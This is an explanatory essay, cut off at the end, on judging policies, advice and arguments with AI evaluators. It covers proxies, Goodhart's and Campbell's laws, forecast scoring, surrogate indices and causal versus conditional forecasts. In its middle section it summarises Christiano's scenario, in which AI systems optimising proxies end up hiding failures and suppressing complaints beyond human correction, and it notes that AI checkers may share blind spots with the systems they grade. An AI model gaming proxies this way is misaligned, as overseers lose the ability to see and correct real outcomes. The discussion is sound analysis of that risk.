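# Using AI to evaluate long-horizon and hard-to-measure outcomes

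## The measurement gap and the idea of closing it with AI

People who make policy, give advice or publish arguments usually have to act long before anyone can tell whether the results are good. Some results take decades to appear, and others, such as whether a debate left its audience wiser, are never quantified. One proposed remedy is to have AI systems judge how good the results will be, early enough to affect the decision.

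Boston faced a decision of this kind in 2005, when Mayor Thomas Menino proposed adding places to the city's public preschools for four-year-olds. A full-day place cost roughly $13,000 in 2020 dollars. The children who had applied for places in 1997 were by then about twelve, so officials could see their state test scores but not whether they would go to college, because even the oldest group would not reach college age until 2011.

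*The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2021) provided the answer sixteen years after the mayor's proposal. The city had more applicants than places and broke ties with random numbers, so chance decided who got an offer for 4,215 of the 8,786 children who first applied between 1997 and 2003. Comparing children who won and lost those ties separates the effect of preschool from the effect of having the sort of parents who apply. Attending preschool raised on-time college enrolment by 8 percentage points from a baseline of 46%, raised high school graduation by 6 points, and reduced suspensions and juvenile incarceration. The estimated effects on state test scores between grades 3 and 10 were all small and statistically insignificant.

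An official who had only the test scores would have concluded that the preschools did very little. Parag Pathak, one of the three economists, said in MIT News' *Study: Preschool gives a big boost to college attendance* that stopping at third grade would give "a totally misleading picture" of the program, though he did not conclude that schools should stop testing. Researchers who tested later groups of Boston children during the preschool year did find gains, but these had vanished by elementary school. Test scores would therefore have supported the program after one year and counted against it a few years later.

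The Boston pattern also appeared in Tennessee. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2010), in *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, followed children whom an experiment there had randomly assigned to classrooms. Those in better classrooms earned more as adults, even though the effect on their test scores had faded in later grades. A classroom counted as better if a child's classmates scored well at the end of the year, so the early test carried information about adult life that the later tests did not.

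### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A test score in these studies is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the outcome that matters. *Ground truth* is the actual answer or outcome that people can score a judgment against. In the Boston study the ground truth is college enrolment, although that is itself a proxy for a good adult life. The *horizon* is the time between a decision or forecast and the outcome it concerns. From a 1997 preschool application to on-time college entry, it is about fourteen years. Gray-Lobe and colleagues quote the economist David Deming as saying that evaluating early childhood programs takes "at least 15-20 years" unless we know how short-run results connect to long-run ones.

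The *measurement gap* is the difference between the outcomes people care about and those they can observe easily and soon enough to act on. Waiting closes part of this gap, because some outcomes, such as college enrolment, come late but are easy to count. It doesn't help with outcomes such as whether a piece of advice was wise, which no official record will ever show.

Boston's test scores could mislead without anyone cheating. Proxies get worse when people have a reason to influence them, which is known as *Goodhart's law*. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's essay *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on the auditing of British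 universities.

Suppose a child's prospects depend on reading, self-control and a dozen other things, but the test covers only reading. While nobody acts on the score, it may rise and fall with the rest. Once teachers' pay depends on it, they have reason to move hours from self-control to reading. Economists formalized this response in the multitask model of incentives. The score then goes up, but it loses the correlation that made it a useful measure of the child's prospects.

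### How language models learn to answer and to grade

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. To turn it into a useful assistant, they have human raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They then fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns each answer a score *r* so that the probability of raters preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher, raters are predicted to choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. The scores are based on what raters liked in the minutes they spent reading, so they don't account for later outcomes, such as whether someone who asked about a mortgage still had the house ten years later.

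In mathematics and programming, developers can train models without a rater. They give the model a problem with a known solution, or a programming task with a set of tests, and let it make many attempts. Software checks each attempt, and training reinforces whatever produced the ones that passed. These checks are inexpensive and can be repeated indefinitely, and a confident tone does not affect the result, though a badly written test can still pass bad code. They require a known solution or a set of tests, which a preschool policy does not have.

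An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted or trained to grade or compare texts. The user supplies the text, some criteria and perhaps a reference answer, and the judge returns a score or picks a winner, often with written reasons. Because this costs little, developers use LLM judges to compare thousands of outputs and to generate the reward signal for training other models. A common way to validate a judge is to compare its verdicts with those of human raters. Agreement shows that the judge can predict the raters' verdicts, but not whether those verdicts are right. *AI evaluator* is the broader term for any AI system used to score a policy, a piece of advice, an argument or another AI's output.

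### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are the easiest of these judgments to grade, provided the outcome eventually shows up. Weather forecasters worked this out early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The scale that now bears Brier's name is, for a yes-or-no event, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the result *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

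Brier score = (p − x)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average across many forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose that in 2005 an adviser gave a 70% probability that Boston's preschools would raise on-time college enrolment. They did, so the adviser scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If they hadn't, the score would have been 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

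Exaggerating does not improve an adviser's expected Brier score, where lower is better. If the adviser believes the probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 90% to sound more decisive gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

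None of this shortens the wait. The adviser from 2005 could not have received a score before 2011. A single good score might also be luck, and building a track record on twenty-year questions takes more than one career.

### Why stronger AI might widen the gap

AI training depends on quick feedback, and an influential argument that AI will make the measurement gap worse starts from this fact. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the argument with an election. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or model Bob's behavior and search the model for the action that wins his vote. Neither method works if you want to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no result comes back in time to learn from. You have to understand what you are doing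 and why it should turn out well. Christiano drew the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising someone's reported life satisfaction and helping that person live a good life.

According to this argument, trial and error works on any goal that people can measure easily over short periods. Machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, so it helps more with those goals than with others. Measurable goals already have an advantage in companies and governments, and machine learning adds to it. People try to use this new power by writing proxies for what they care about and giving those proxies to AI systems.

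Heavy optimization makes the proxies diverge from the aims behind them. In Christiano's example, law enforcement reduces complaints and raises the reported sense of security, but eventually does so by hiding its own failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people notice such problems and correct the proxies. As the systems grow more complicated, this becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, and the corrections are also found by trial and error, using another measurable target.

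This story doesn't require any AI system to disobey anyone. Christiano described it in the comments under the essay as the case "where our only problem is specifying goals". It describes what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users actually want. Christiano's median expectation was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

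*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) adds reasons why people might see the trouble coming and carry on anyway. A police chief who realizes that predictive software is distorting the department's work may still keep it, because dropping it would probably worsen the crime figures on which the chief's career depends. People would also disagree in good faith about whether anything had gone wrong, since by most standards they would be better off for a while.

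All of this is reasoning about incentives and search, and no data supports it. The least certain step is the assumption that habits learned in training carry over to use. A system trained on quick tasks won't necessarily prefer quick measures when it works on slow tasks.

### A model in which checking falls behind

Where Christiano was concerned with the pursuit of goals, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, look at the cost of checking the work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) The three economists arrange all tasks on a scale *i* from 0 to 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and give each task two costs:

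Cost to automate: c_A(i) = i / K_C

Cost to verify: c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

K_C is computing power combined with reusable knowledge, w is the wage, t(i) is the delay before the true result of task *i* is known, and S is the stock of human experience. A firm automates a task when c_A falls below the wage. It can afford to check the result only when c_H falls below its verification budget, B.

The cost of verifying work rises in direct proportion to the delay before its results appear. If the expert's wage and experience are the same, work whose results appear after twenty years costs twenty times as much to verify as work whose results appear after one. Catalini and colleagues count the whole period in which the expert remains answerable for an error that nobody has found yet, even though the two reports might take equally long to read. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned expert can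 partly foresee how a slow task will end. But if experts' wages rise faster than their experience, the best-qualified checkers become more expensive per task.

In the paper's model, as computing power grows, the cost to automate falls toward zero for every task, and the share of tasks worth automating climbs toward 100%. Nothing similar lowers the cost to verify, which depends on human experience. That experience builds up through practice and fades without it, and automation removes the routine work on which junior staff used to practice. The paper's "Measurability Gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It is narrower than the measurement gap defined above, but long delays widen both.

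Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. The fields they consider prohibitively expensive to audit include macroeconomic policy, corporate strategy and venture capital. They call such work "dangerously easy to fake", because persuasive prose and good quarterly figures can pass for success until the real result is known.

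The paper presents a theoretical model with no estimates from data, and the curves in its figures are illustrations. The core version takes the wage, the verification budget and the path of computing power as given. It assumes that verification costs rise in step with delay and that people do less routine work as machines do more. The widening gap follows fairly directly from letting computing power grow without limit while tying verification to human hours. Anyone who thinks checking could also become cheap will want to loosen the second assumption, and the paper lists some ways to do so, including monitoring tools that shorten the delay and liability rules that give firms a reason to spend more on checking.

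In the model, using AI as the checker lowers the cost of verification as computing power grows, so more tasks appear to pass. Catalini and colleagues add a penalty for errors that the checking system shares with the system it checks, and set it far above the neutral value of 1. With that penalty, recorded verification can hold steady while the work drifts away from what people intended. The size of the penalty is another assumption, and only experiments can show how many blind spots real AI evaluators share with the systems they grade.

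### Three proposals and an objection

Three kinds of proposal would put AI evaluators to work where results come late or resist counting.

One way AI might help close the measurement gap is by forecasting the effects of policies. An official would ask an AI system how likely a preschool expansion is to raise college enrolment, and get a probability before the vote instead of an estimate sixteen years after it. The system's Brier scores on questions that resolve sooner would give some idea of how far to trust its longer-term forecasts.

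Advice needs a different standard, because two people can reasonably want different things from the same career or medical decision. The AI evaluator would assess whether advice served a person well in that person's own considered judgment. It might use ratings that people give after seeing how things turned out, or predict what they would approve of if they had the relevant information and time to think.

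The remaining proposal is to use AI to grade the epistemic quality of arguments and information. The evaluator would assess whether the evidence in an article supports its conclusion, or whether a contribution to a public debate leaves readers better informed. Often no later event could prove the grade right or wrong.

All three face the *circularity objection*, which is that AI evaluators will reproduce the bias they should correct because developers build and validate them on checkable signals. These signals are features that someone can verify quickly, whether or not they track what matters.

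## What judging policies by numbers taught before AI

Anyone who evaluates a policy, with or without AI, first has to choose what to count. Governments made that choice many times in the twentieth century, and they made two kinds of mistakes. They sometimes counted the wrong thing because it was easy to count, and sometimes chose a sensible measure but made it unreliable by attaching rewards to it.

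### Looking where measurement is easy

The *streetlight effect* is the habit of searching where measurement is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because that is where the light is. An evaluator of Boston's preschools would have made this mistake by looking only at test scores, which the state was already collecting.

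Between 1993 and 2010, the American housing program HOPE VI spent $17 billion replacing 262 run-down public housing projects with a mix of market-rate and subsidized homes. The quick way to judge it is to compare each neighborhood's average income before and after. In *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026) found that the average household income of adults in these neighborhoods rose by 45% relative to similar projects outside the program. But when they followed individuals through tax records, they found that the average had risen because richer people moved in, and that the adults who had lived there beforehand earned no more than they otherwise would have.

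The program did help children. Those who moved into the rebuilt public housing units earned 16% more in their late twenties and early thirties than children in the comparison projects. The 45% figure was accurate, and nobody had tampered with it, but it measured who lived in the neighborhood rather than what the program did for people. It therefore suggested a benefit for adults that did not exist and gave no information about the benefit for children, which took decades to appear.

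### Campbell's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the other kind of mistake in the 1970s. According to *Campbell's law*, the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law is mostly about the number becoming less useful as a measure, while Campbell's law adds that the schools or police forces being measured get worse too.

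The streetlight effect can occur whenever an evaluator has limited time or data. Campbell's law applies when people have something to gain from the result, and they can distort even a well-chosen measure. Better data fixes the streetlight effect but may not help with this distortion, since people will start to game the new data once their jobs depend on it.

Campbell gave the example of Chicago, where officials guarded the vote count with elaborate precautions and the census with very few. Yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while for decades hardly anyone used the census for political decisions, so few people had a reason to falsify it.

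Much of the evidence comes from schools. Around 1970, the Texarkana schools hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the children answers to questions that would be on the final test. In the early 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding schools for results on a new state test. Fourth-grade reading scores on it rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, enough to move an average pupil past roughly 77% of the original group. Kentucky's fourth-graders did not improve on the national reading test, which carried no rewards. In Chicago, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for suspicious strings of identical answers and for score gains that vanished the next year. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), they estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5%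 of elementary classrooms each year.

The American army's body counts in Vietnam began as an attempt to get better figures for enemy casualties. Early estimates were implausibly large and impossible to check, so the Pentagon switched to counting only the bodies left on the battlefield. This would miss some deaths, but it was supposed to be hard to exaggerate. The army then used the count to judge individual units, and senior officers pressed field commanders for high numbers, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. They could do so easily because it was hard to tell fighters from civilians in a guerrilla war. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had commanded in Vietnam and reported in *The War Managers* (1977) that 61% of them said the counts were often inflated.

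Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. These cases show that corruption happens, but not how often, or how strong the rewards have to be before it starts.

### Why weak rewards can be best

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when it makes sense for an employer to reward measured results at all if a worker has several tasks and some are easier to measure than others. One of their examples was a teacher paid by test scores, who has reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out.

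In the simplest version, the employer pays a fixed sum plus an amount α for each unit of measured performance. The best α is the one that maximizes the joint benefit to employer and worker:

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r α² σ²

Here t is the effort the worker puts into each task, B is the value of the work to the employer, and C is its cost to the worker. The last term is the cost of making pay depend on luck. It grows with the worker's dislike of risk (r), the noise in the measure (σ²) and the square of the reward. The difficulty is that the worker chooses t to suit the pay.

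Take a teacher who spends *m* hours a week on skills that the test measures and *u* hours on skills that it doesn't. With a bonus of *b* for each measured hour, suppose the teacher picks the hours that maximize

b·m + 6(m + u) − ½m² − ½u² − ½m·u

The second term is the satisfaction of teaching. The remaining terms represent fatigue, and the last one makes each task more tiring as the teacher does more of the other. Solving this gives m = 4 + 4b/3 and u = 4 − 2b/3. If the pupils need both kinds of skill, we can model the value to them as m × u.

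| Bonus *b* | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The small bonus does some good, because the teacher works nine hours instead of eight and gives up only one hour of unmeasured teaching. Doubling the bonus removes the gain. With the largest bonus, the pupils learn nothing outside the test, and the value to them is zero. Yet measured effort rises with each increase in the bonus, so an official who saw only the scores would choose the largest one.

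Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly analyze a starker case, in which the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, not on how it is split between tasks. Any bonus then pulls all the effort into the measured task, so the best contract can be a flat salary, even if the scores are accurate. More generally, the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the tasks competing with it get harder to measure. An evaluator therefore can't decide how much weight to give a good measure by studying that measure alone.

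The paper also suggests that employers can address this problem by putting the easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and the others in another job with weak rewards. A school might pay a reading tutor by results and keep the classroom teacher on a salary. This only works if the tasks can be separated, which is doubtful for much of teaching.

### Why people still demand numbers

The historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) explains why the public often won't let experienced people decide without numbers. In Porter's account, officials adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defenses, developed uniform methods of cost-benefit analysis while railroads, electricity companies and rival agencies were attacking its projects. French state engineers also made calculations, but their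 secure place in the country's elite let them rely more openly on their own judgment.

A rule that outsiders can check makes it harder for officials to favor their friends, which has some value even if the rule is a mediocre guide to which dam to build. Porter's argument explains why numbers carry authority but doesn't show that they are accurate.

Discretion also makes failure easier to hide. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) warned that a political system that has committed in advance to the success of its reforms "cannot tolerate learning of failure". Despite everything that could go wrong with measurement, he wanted more of it in social programs, including random assignment wherever a program had more applicants than places.

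Unaided experts also tend to predict less accurately than simple formulas. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared the two on questions such as how a patient would respond to treatment. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only eight of the studies. One reason is that experts, unlike formulas, often give different answers when shown the same facts twice.

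This is good evidence for using formulas, but it comes from questions whose answers researchers could look up afterwards. It is much weaker evidence about whether a formula would beat an experienced teacher at judging a child's curiosity, because there is no agreed answer to score them against.

### When the later data disagree

An evaluator can choose a good measure and still measure too early. Between 1994 and 1998, the US government ran a housing experiment called Moving to Opportunity in five large cities. It enrolled 4,604 families living in high-poverty public or subsidized housing and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received vouchers that, for the first year, they could use only in low-poverty neighborhoods. Another received ordinary housing vouchers, and the third received no vouchers.

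Early studies found that adults who moved had better mental and physical health but did not earn more. The government's final evaluation, in 2011, found no economic gains for the children either. This evidence made it reasonable to suspect that neighborhoods mattered little for earnings.

Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, linked the families to federal tax records up to 2012. Children who were under 13 when their families entered the experiment, and whose families used the restricted vouchers, earned $3,477 a year more in their mid-twenties, or 31% more than the control group's average of $11,270. The earlier finding about adults held up, as the new estimate for them was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for children who were already teenagers were mostly negative too, though usually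 not significant.

The earlier researchers missed the effect because their data ended too soon, not because they miscalculated. Their earnings records stopped in 2008, when there were only 552 observations of the younger children's earnings at age 24 or above. So they measured earnings between the ages of 16 and 21, when the effect is close to zero even in the newer data. It appears only once the children finish their education and start work. The researchers also averaged the younger children with the teenagers, which hid the effect further.

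Anyone who splits an experiment into enough subgroups will find an impressive result by luck. The three economists had a good answer to this, because they had predicted the age pattern beforehand from a separate study of more than five million families. They also randomly reshuffled the families among the groups 5,000 times, and fewer than 1% of the reshuffles produced a subgroup with results as strong as the real ones across all five main outcomes.

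The delay could have been expensive. The study estimated that a family with two young children would eventually pay an extra $22,400 in federal taxes, in present value, while the counseling that helped the family move cost $3,783. If the earnings gain lasts throughout the children's careers, as the estimate assumes, an official who had rejected such vouchers in 2011 to save money would have cost the government money.

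There was a similar case in Chicago, where the city demolished public housing and families had to leave. An early study found no effect on the displaced children's results at school, but *Moved to Opportunity* (Chyn, 2018) found that these children earned more as adults.

### Predicting the late result from early ones

Officials who have to decide this year can't wait for a twenty-year follow-up, so they usually look at several early results and decide informally which ones matter. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proposed replacing that judgment with weights taken from data. The *surrogate index* is a prediction of the long-term outcome from a set of short-term measures, called surrogates.

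The method needs two sets of people. The first took part in an experiment, so we know who received the program and what happened to them soon afterwards, but not how they fared in the long run. The second is an older group whose early and late outcomes are both on record. If Y is the long-term outcome, S the short-term measures and X each person's characteristics beforehand, the older group gives us the index:

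μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average long-term outcome of people with given early results and a given background. We then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the two arms:

estimated long-term effect = average μ with the program − average μ without it

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each point in reading with a rate 1 point higher. The predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

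This is right only if the experiment is sound, as it is with random assignment, and the two groups are *comparable*, meaning that the same early results and background lead to the same later outcomes on average in both. The most demanding assumption is *surrogacy*, which means that the program's whole long-term effect runs through the short-term measures. Once we know someone's early results and background, knowing whether they received the program must not help us predict their long-term outcome.

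Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of data from a California job program for welfare recipients. In Riverside County, random assignment to the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. They set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them with an index built from the records of 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares their predictions with simpler ones made by assuming that the average effect so far will continue.

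| Quarters of data used | Assuming the early effect continues | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index was within half a point of the nine-year result. The simpler approach gave nearly double the true figure, because the program's effect was large at first and then faded. But with only one quarter of data, the index was much too low. Someone without the nine-year results could not have known that six quarters would be enough.

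The test of comparability failed. People in Riverside had somewhat lower long-term employment than people elsewhere with the same early results, and the difference was too large to be due to chance. The estimate may have stayed accurate anyway because a shortfall that affects both arms of an experiment equally cancels out when we subtract one from the other, but we can't generally count on this. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so we can't tell from them whether the program helped.

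An official using the method in practice would be in a harder position than the economists were, because testing the assumptions requires the late outcomes, which the official doesn't have. Athey and colleagues prove that nothing in the two data sets can reveal a violation of those assumptions. They therefore propose building, field by field, a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in past studies. If six quarters of employment data proved to be a good surrogate for many job programs, people could use them for the next one with more confidence.

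The Boston preschools show how the index can fail when it leaves out the short-term change that led to the long-term benefit. An index made only from the children's later test scores would have predicted little effect on college enrolment, whatever weights it gave them. Adding school discipline records might have captured some of the benefit, since suspensions fell.

The weights can also be wrong. Motivated people may find work sooner and also keep it longer, in which case weights based on old records will overstate the benefit of early employment, because some of that benefit comes from motivation. A program that pushes everyone into a quick job will then look better than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden causes can even reverse the answer. For example, a change to an online service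 may raise engagement in the short run but lower the number of customers who stay. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases with hidden causes, but it requires further assumptions.

Technology companies routinely use surrogates, and they can check them sooner because their long-term results often arrive within weeks. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with the results after 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, the index identified only 65 to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results showed to be worth launching. High overall agreement is easier to achieve if most changes make no detectable difference, so the second figure matters more to someone looking for improvements.

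Even so, the index can be much better than a raw early number. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used it to decide which customers a company should target. After the first month, the index's estimates matched the effect on 18-month revenue. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months was not detectably better than the company's existing practice.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that practitioners at companies also use the term more loosely, for any formula that turns short-run effects into a long-run estimate. The simplest formula uses the early effect on a metric as the estimate, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. This is close to the method that gave nearly double the true effect in Riverside, though a well-chosen factor would account for some of the effect's fading.

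Campbell's law applies to surrogates too. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that learns from its informative advertisements that clicks predict purchases. If it then judges new advertisements by clicks, clickbait will score well even though it sells nothing. Also measuring the time people spend on the website should help, just as using several tests makes it harder for a school to teach to any one of them. But the old records come from a time when people had less reason to chase the surrogates, and the surrogates may stop predicting the outcome once people do.

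The index also requires records of late outcomes, which are used to set its weights. For a policy unlike anything in those records, officials have to rely on forecasts from people or AI.

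## Asking AI what a policy will cause

When no past records fit a policy, an official can ask an AI forecaster, a language model set up to search the web, weigh what it finds and return a probability. The forecaster answers in minutes, but the official must first name a goal, turn it into questions that someone can later settle, and list the alternatives. After getting a forecast for each alternative, the official must combine the forecasts and record them for scoring. Any of these steps can leave out something the official cared about.

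### From a goal to a question

Even naming a policy's goal leaves things out. A city might expand preschool to help children later in life and also to let their parents work. An official who writes down only "more children go to college" has left out the aim of helping parents work.

Much more of a goal can be lost when it is turned into a forecasting question. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists recently set out to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, used an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch to estimate their chances. Because forecasters need precise questions, the essay asked how likely the rate of colds was to fall by half by 2040. The forecaster took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival company's AI gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone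 with an exceptional record on such questions, gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording.

The three answers agree well, but they all take the question as given. One of the four obstacles FutureSearch's forecaster listed was "Measurement may be impossible". The United States does not routinely count colds across its population, and the pandemic distorted the years that would serve as the baseline. So the 7% is roughly the chance that colds halve and that somebody can show it. A 14% chance of halving colds, with even odds of being able to prove it, would produce the same number. The philanthropists presumably care about the chance of halving colds, but only the 7% forecast will ever be scored. A project that cut colds by 40% would also count as a failure.

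A *resolution rule* settles such matters in advance by specifying the data source, the date and the threshold. It should also cover what happens if the data never appear. An official can get some of the information the question leaves out by asking separately how likely usable data are to exist.

FutureSearch had the same difficulty with grants. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), written by an employee, describes running the company's forecaster on 18 funding proposals in AI safety. Donors want to know a grant's impact, but people can reasonably disagree about that, so the company asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a publicly documented action that required significant commitment and relied on the project's work. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the question was whether 250 sitting parliamentarians would put their names to its public statements.

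Uptake by influential people is a reasonable proxy, but it didn't suit every project. FutureSearch left out proposals such as community resources and projects to raise public awareness because this question was harder to ask about them, not because anyone had judged them to be worse. The employee also warned that the forecaster gives too little attention to red flags that barely change the probability, even if a donor would want to know about them.

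Asking several narrow questions can lose less information than asking one broad question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress Forecasting* (2024) describes a pilot in which human experts reviewed five life-science proposals. The organizers and each project's leaders agreed on two milestones per proposal, and the reviewers forecast each milestone separately. Project leaders have a reason to suggest easy milestones, but trivial ones should not have earned much credit because the reviewers forecast *expected utility*, which combines the chance of success with its impact.

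### Getting the forecasts and keeping them

The alternatives should include doing nothing, described as carefully as any other option. If one donor turns down an application, another may fund it, in which case the first donor's money makes less difference. FutureSearch's standard instructions tell the forecaster to count such reactions, but the sample code in its *Forecast a Decision* tells the forecaster to assume that no other funder will fill the gap. Either approach can be sensible, but a grant will look more effective if the forecaster assumes that nobody else would pay.

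The company has its forecaster research all the alternatives together, since separate runs can produce different forecasts for reasons unrelated to the decision. The forecaster estimated ControlAI's chance of reaching its target at 39% with no grant, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a full grant of $171,000 raised the estimated chance of success only from 78% to 81%.

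Another way to get a forecast is to have a language model play the people whom the policy affects, with and without the policy, and compare their answers. These simulated people can seem realistic without helping to predict the policy's effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared how closely such simulations matched individual answers with how well they predicted the average effect of an intervention. Simulations that matched the answers about equally well could differ widely in how accurately they predicted the effect. Choosing prompts for their realism could even make the estimated effect less accurate. The researchers chose prompts using data only from untreated people, which is also all that is available when forecasting a policy that nobody has tried. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) adds that most of the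 encouraging evidence comes from online experiments in which people read a text and report an attitude, a setting quite different from a vaccination campaign.

Averaging several forecasts of the same outcome helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes, so asking one model repeatedly is a poor way to get forecasts to average. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, sent identical requests to six models twice and found that the two sets of forecasts from the same model had a correlation of 97% on average.

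An official may also have to add up different outcomes, such as college enrolment and the cost to taxpayers, and decide how much each is worth. Accurate forecasts don't settle that. An average also doesn't show how uncertain an effect is. When Vivalt picked the top tenth of effects by an optimistic estimate (the 90th percentile) instead of the mean, between 21% and 40% of the picks changed, depending on the model and the period.

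Finally, the official should record the exact wording, the alternatives, the assumptions, the model and the probabilities before the decision. Otherwise people can reinterpret a bad forecast once they know the result. Even with careful records, it may be impossible to score a forecast. Vivalt drew 14,103 questions from the advance plans of 39 economics papers, but only 1,459 could be matched to a comparable published result and passed a series of checks. The researchers had written down beforehand what they would measure, which most policymakers don't do.

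### Conditional and causal forecasts

An official could follow all these steps and still get a badly misleading answer by asking for the wrong kind of probability. A *conditional forecast* is the probability of an outcome Y given that we observe an event X, written P(Y | X). A *causal forecast* is the probability of Y if someone brings about X while everything before X stays the same, written P(Y | do(X)).

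The two can differ greatly. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight gives the example of vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner and richer, and they smoke less. Randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026) reports the same kind of answer about a law. An employee asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, about a pause on training the most advanced AI systems. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage if the United States legislated such a pause before the end of 2026, and an 8% chance if it did not.

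The model gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. Its written reasoning was that a government so opposed to a pause would change course within weeks only after a severe shock. That shock would account for both the law and the damage. The result is a sensible conditional forecast, but it doesn't show what a pause would do, and a senior policymaker might wrongly conclude from it that a pause makes disaster nearly eight times as likely.

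An invented case makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose a shock has a 2% chance of happening. The law passes with probability 50% after a shock and 0.5% otherwise. The chance of damage is as follows:

| | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| After a shock | 80% | 70% |
| No shock | 8% | 6% |

The law reduces the risk in both rows. To get the conditional forecast, we work out how often the law passes, which is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0149. Shocks account for 0.01 of that, so if we see the law pass, there is a 67% chance that a shock has occurred, compared with about 1% if we see it fail.

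P(damage | law) = 0.67 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.06 ≈ 49%

P(damage | no law) = 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.08 ≈ 9%

In the causal forecast, the chance of a shock stays at 2% whether or not the legislature passes the law, because the law can't cause a shock that came before it.

P(damage | do(law)) = 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.06 ≈ 7.3%

P(damage | do(no law)) = 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.08 ≈ 9.4%

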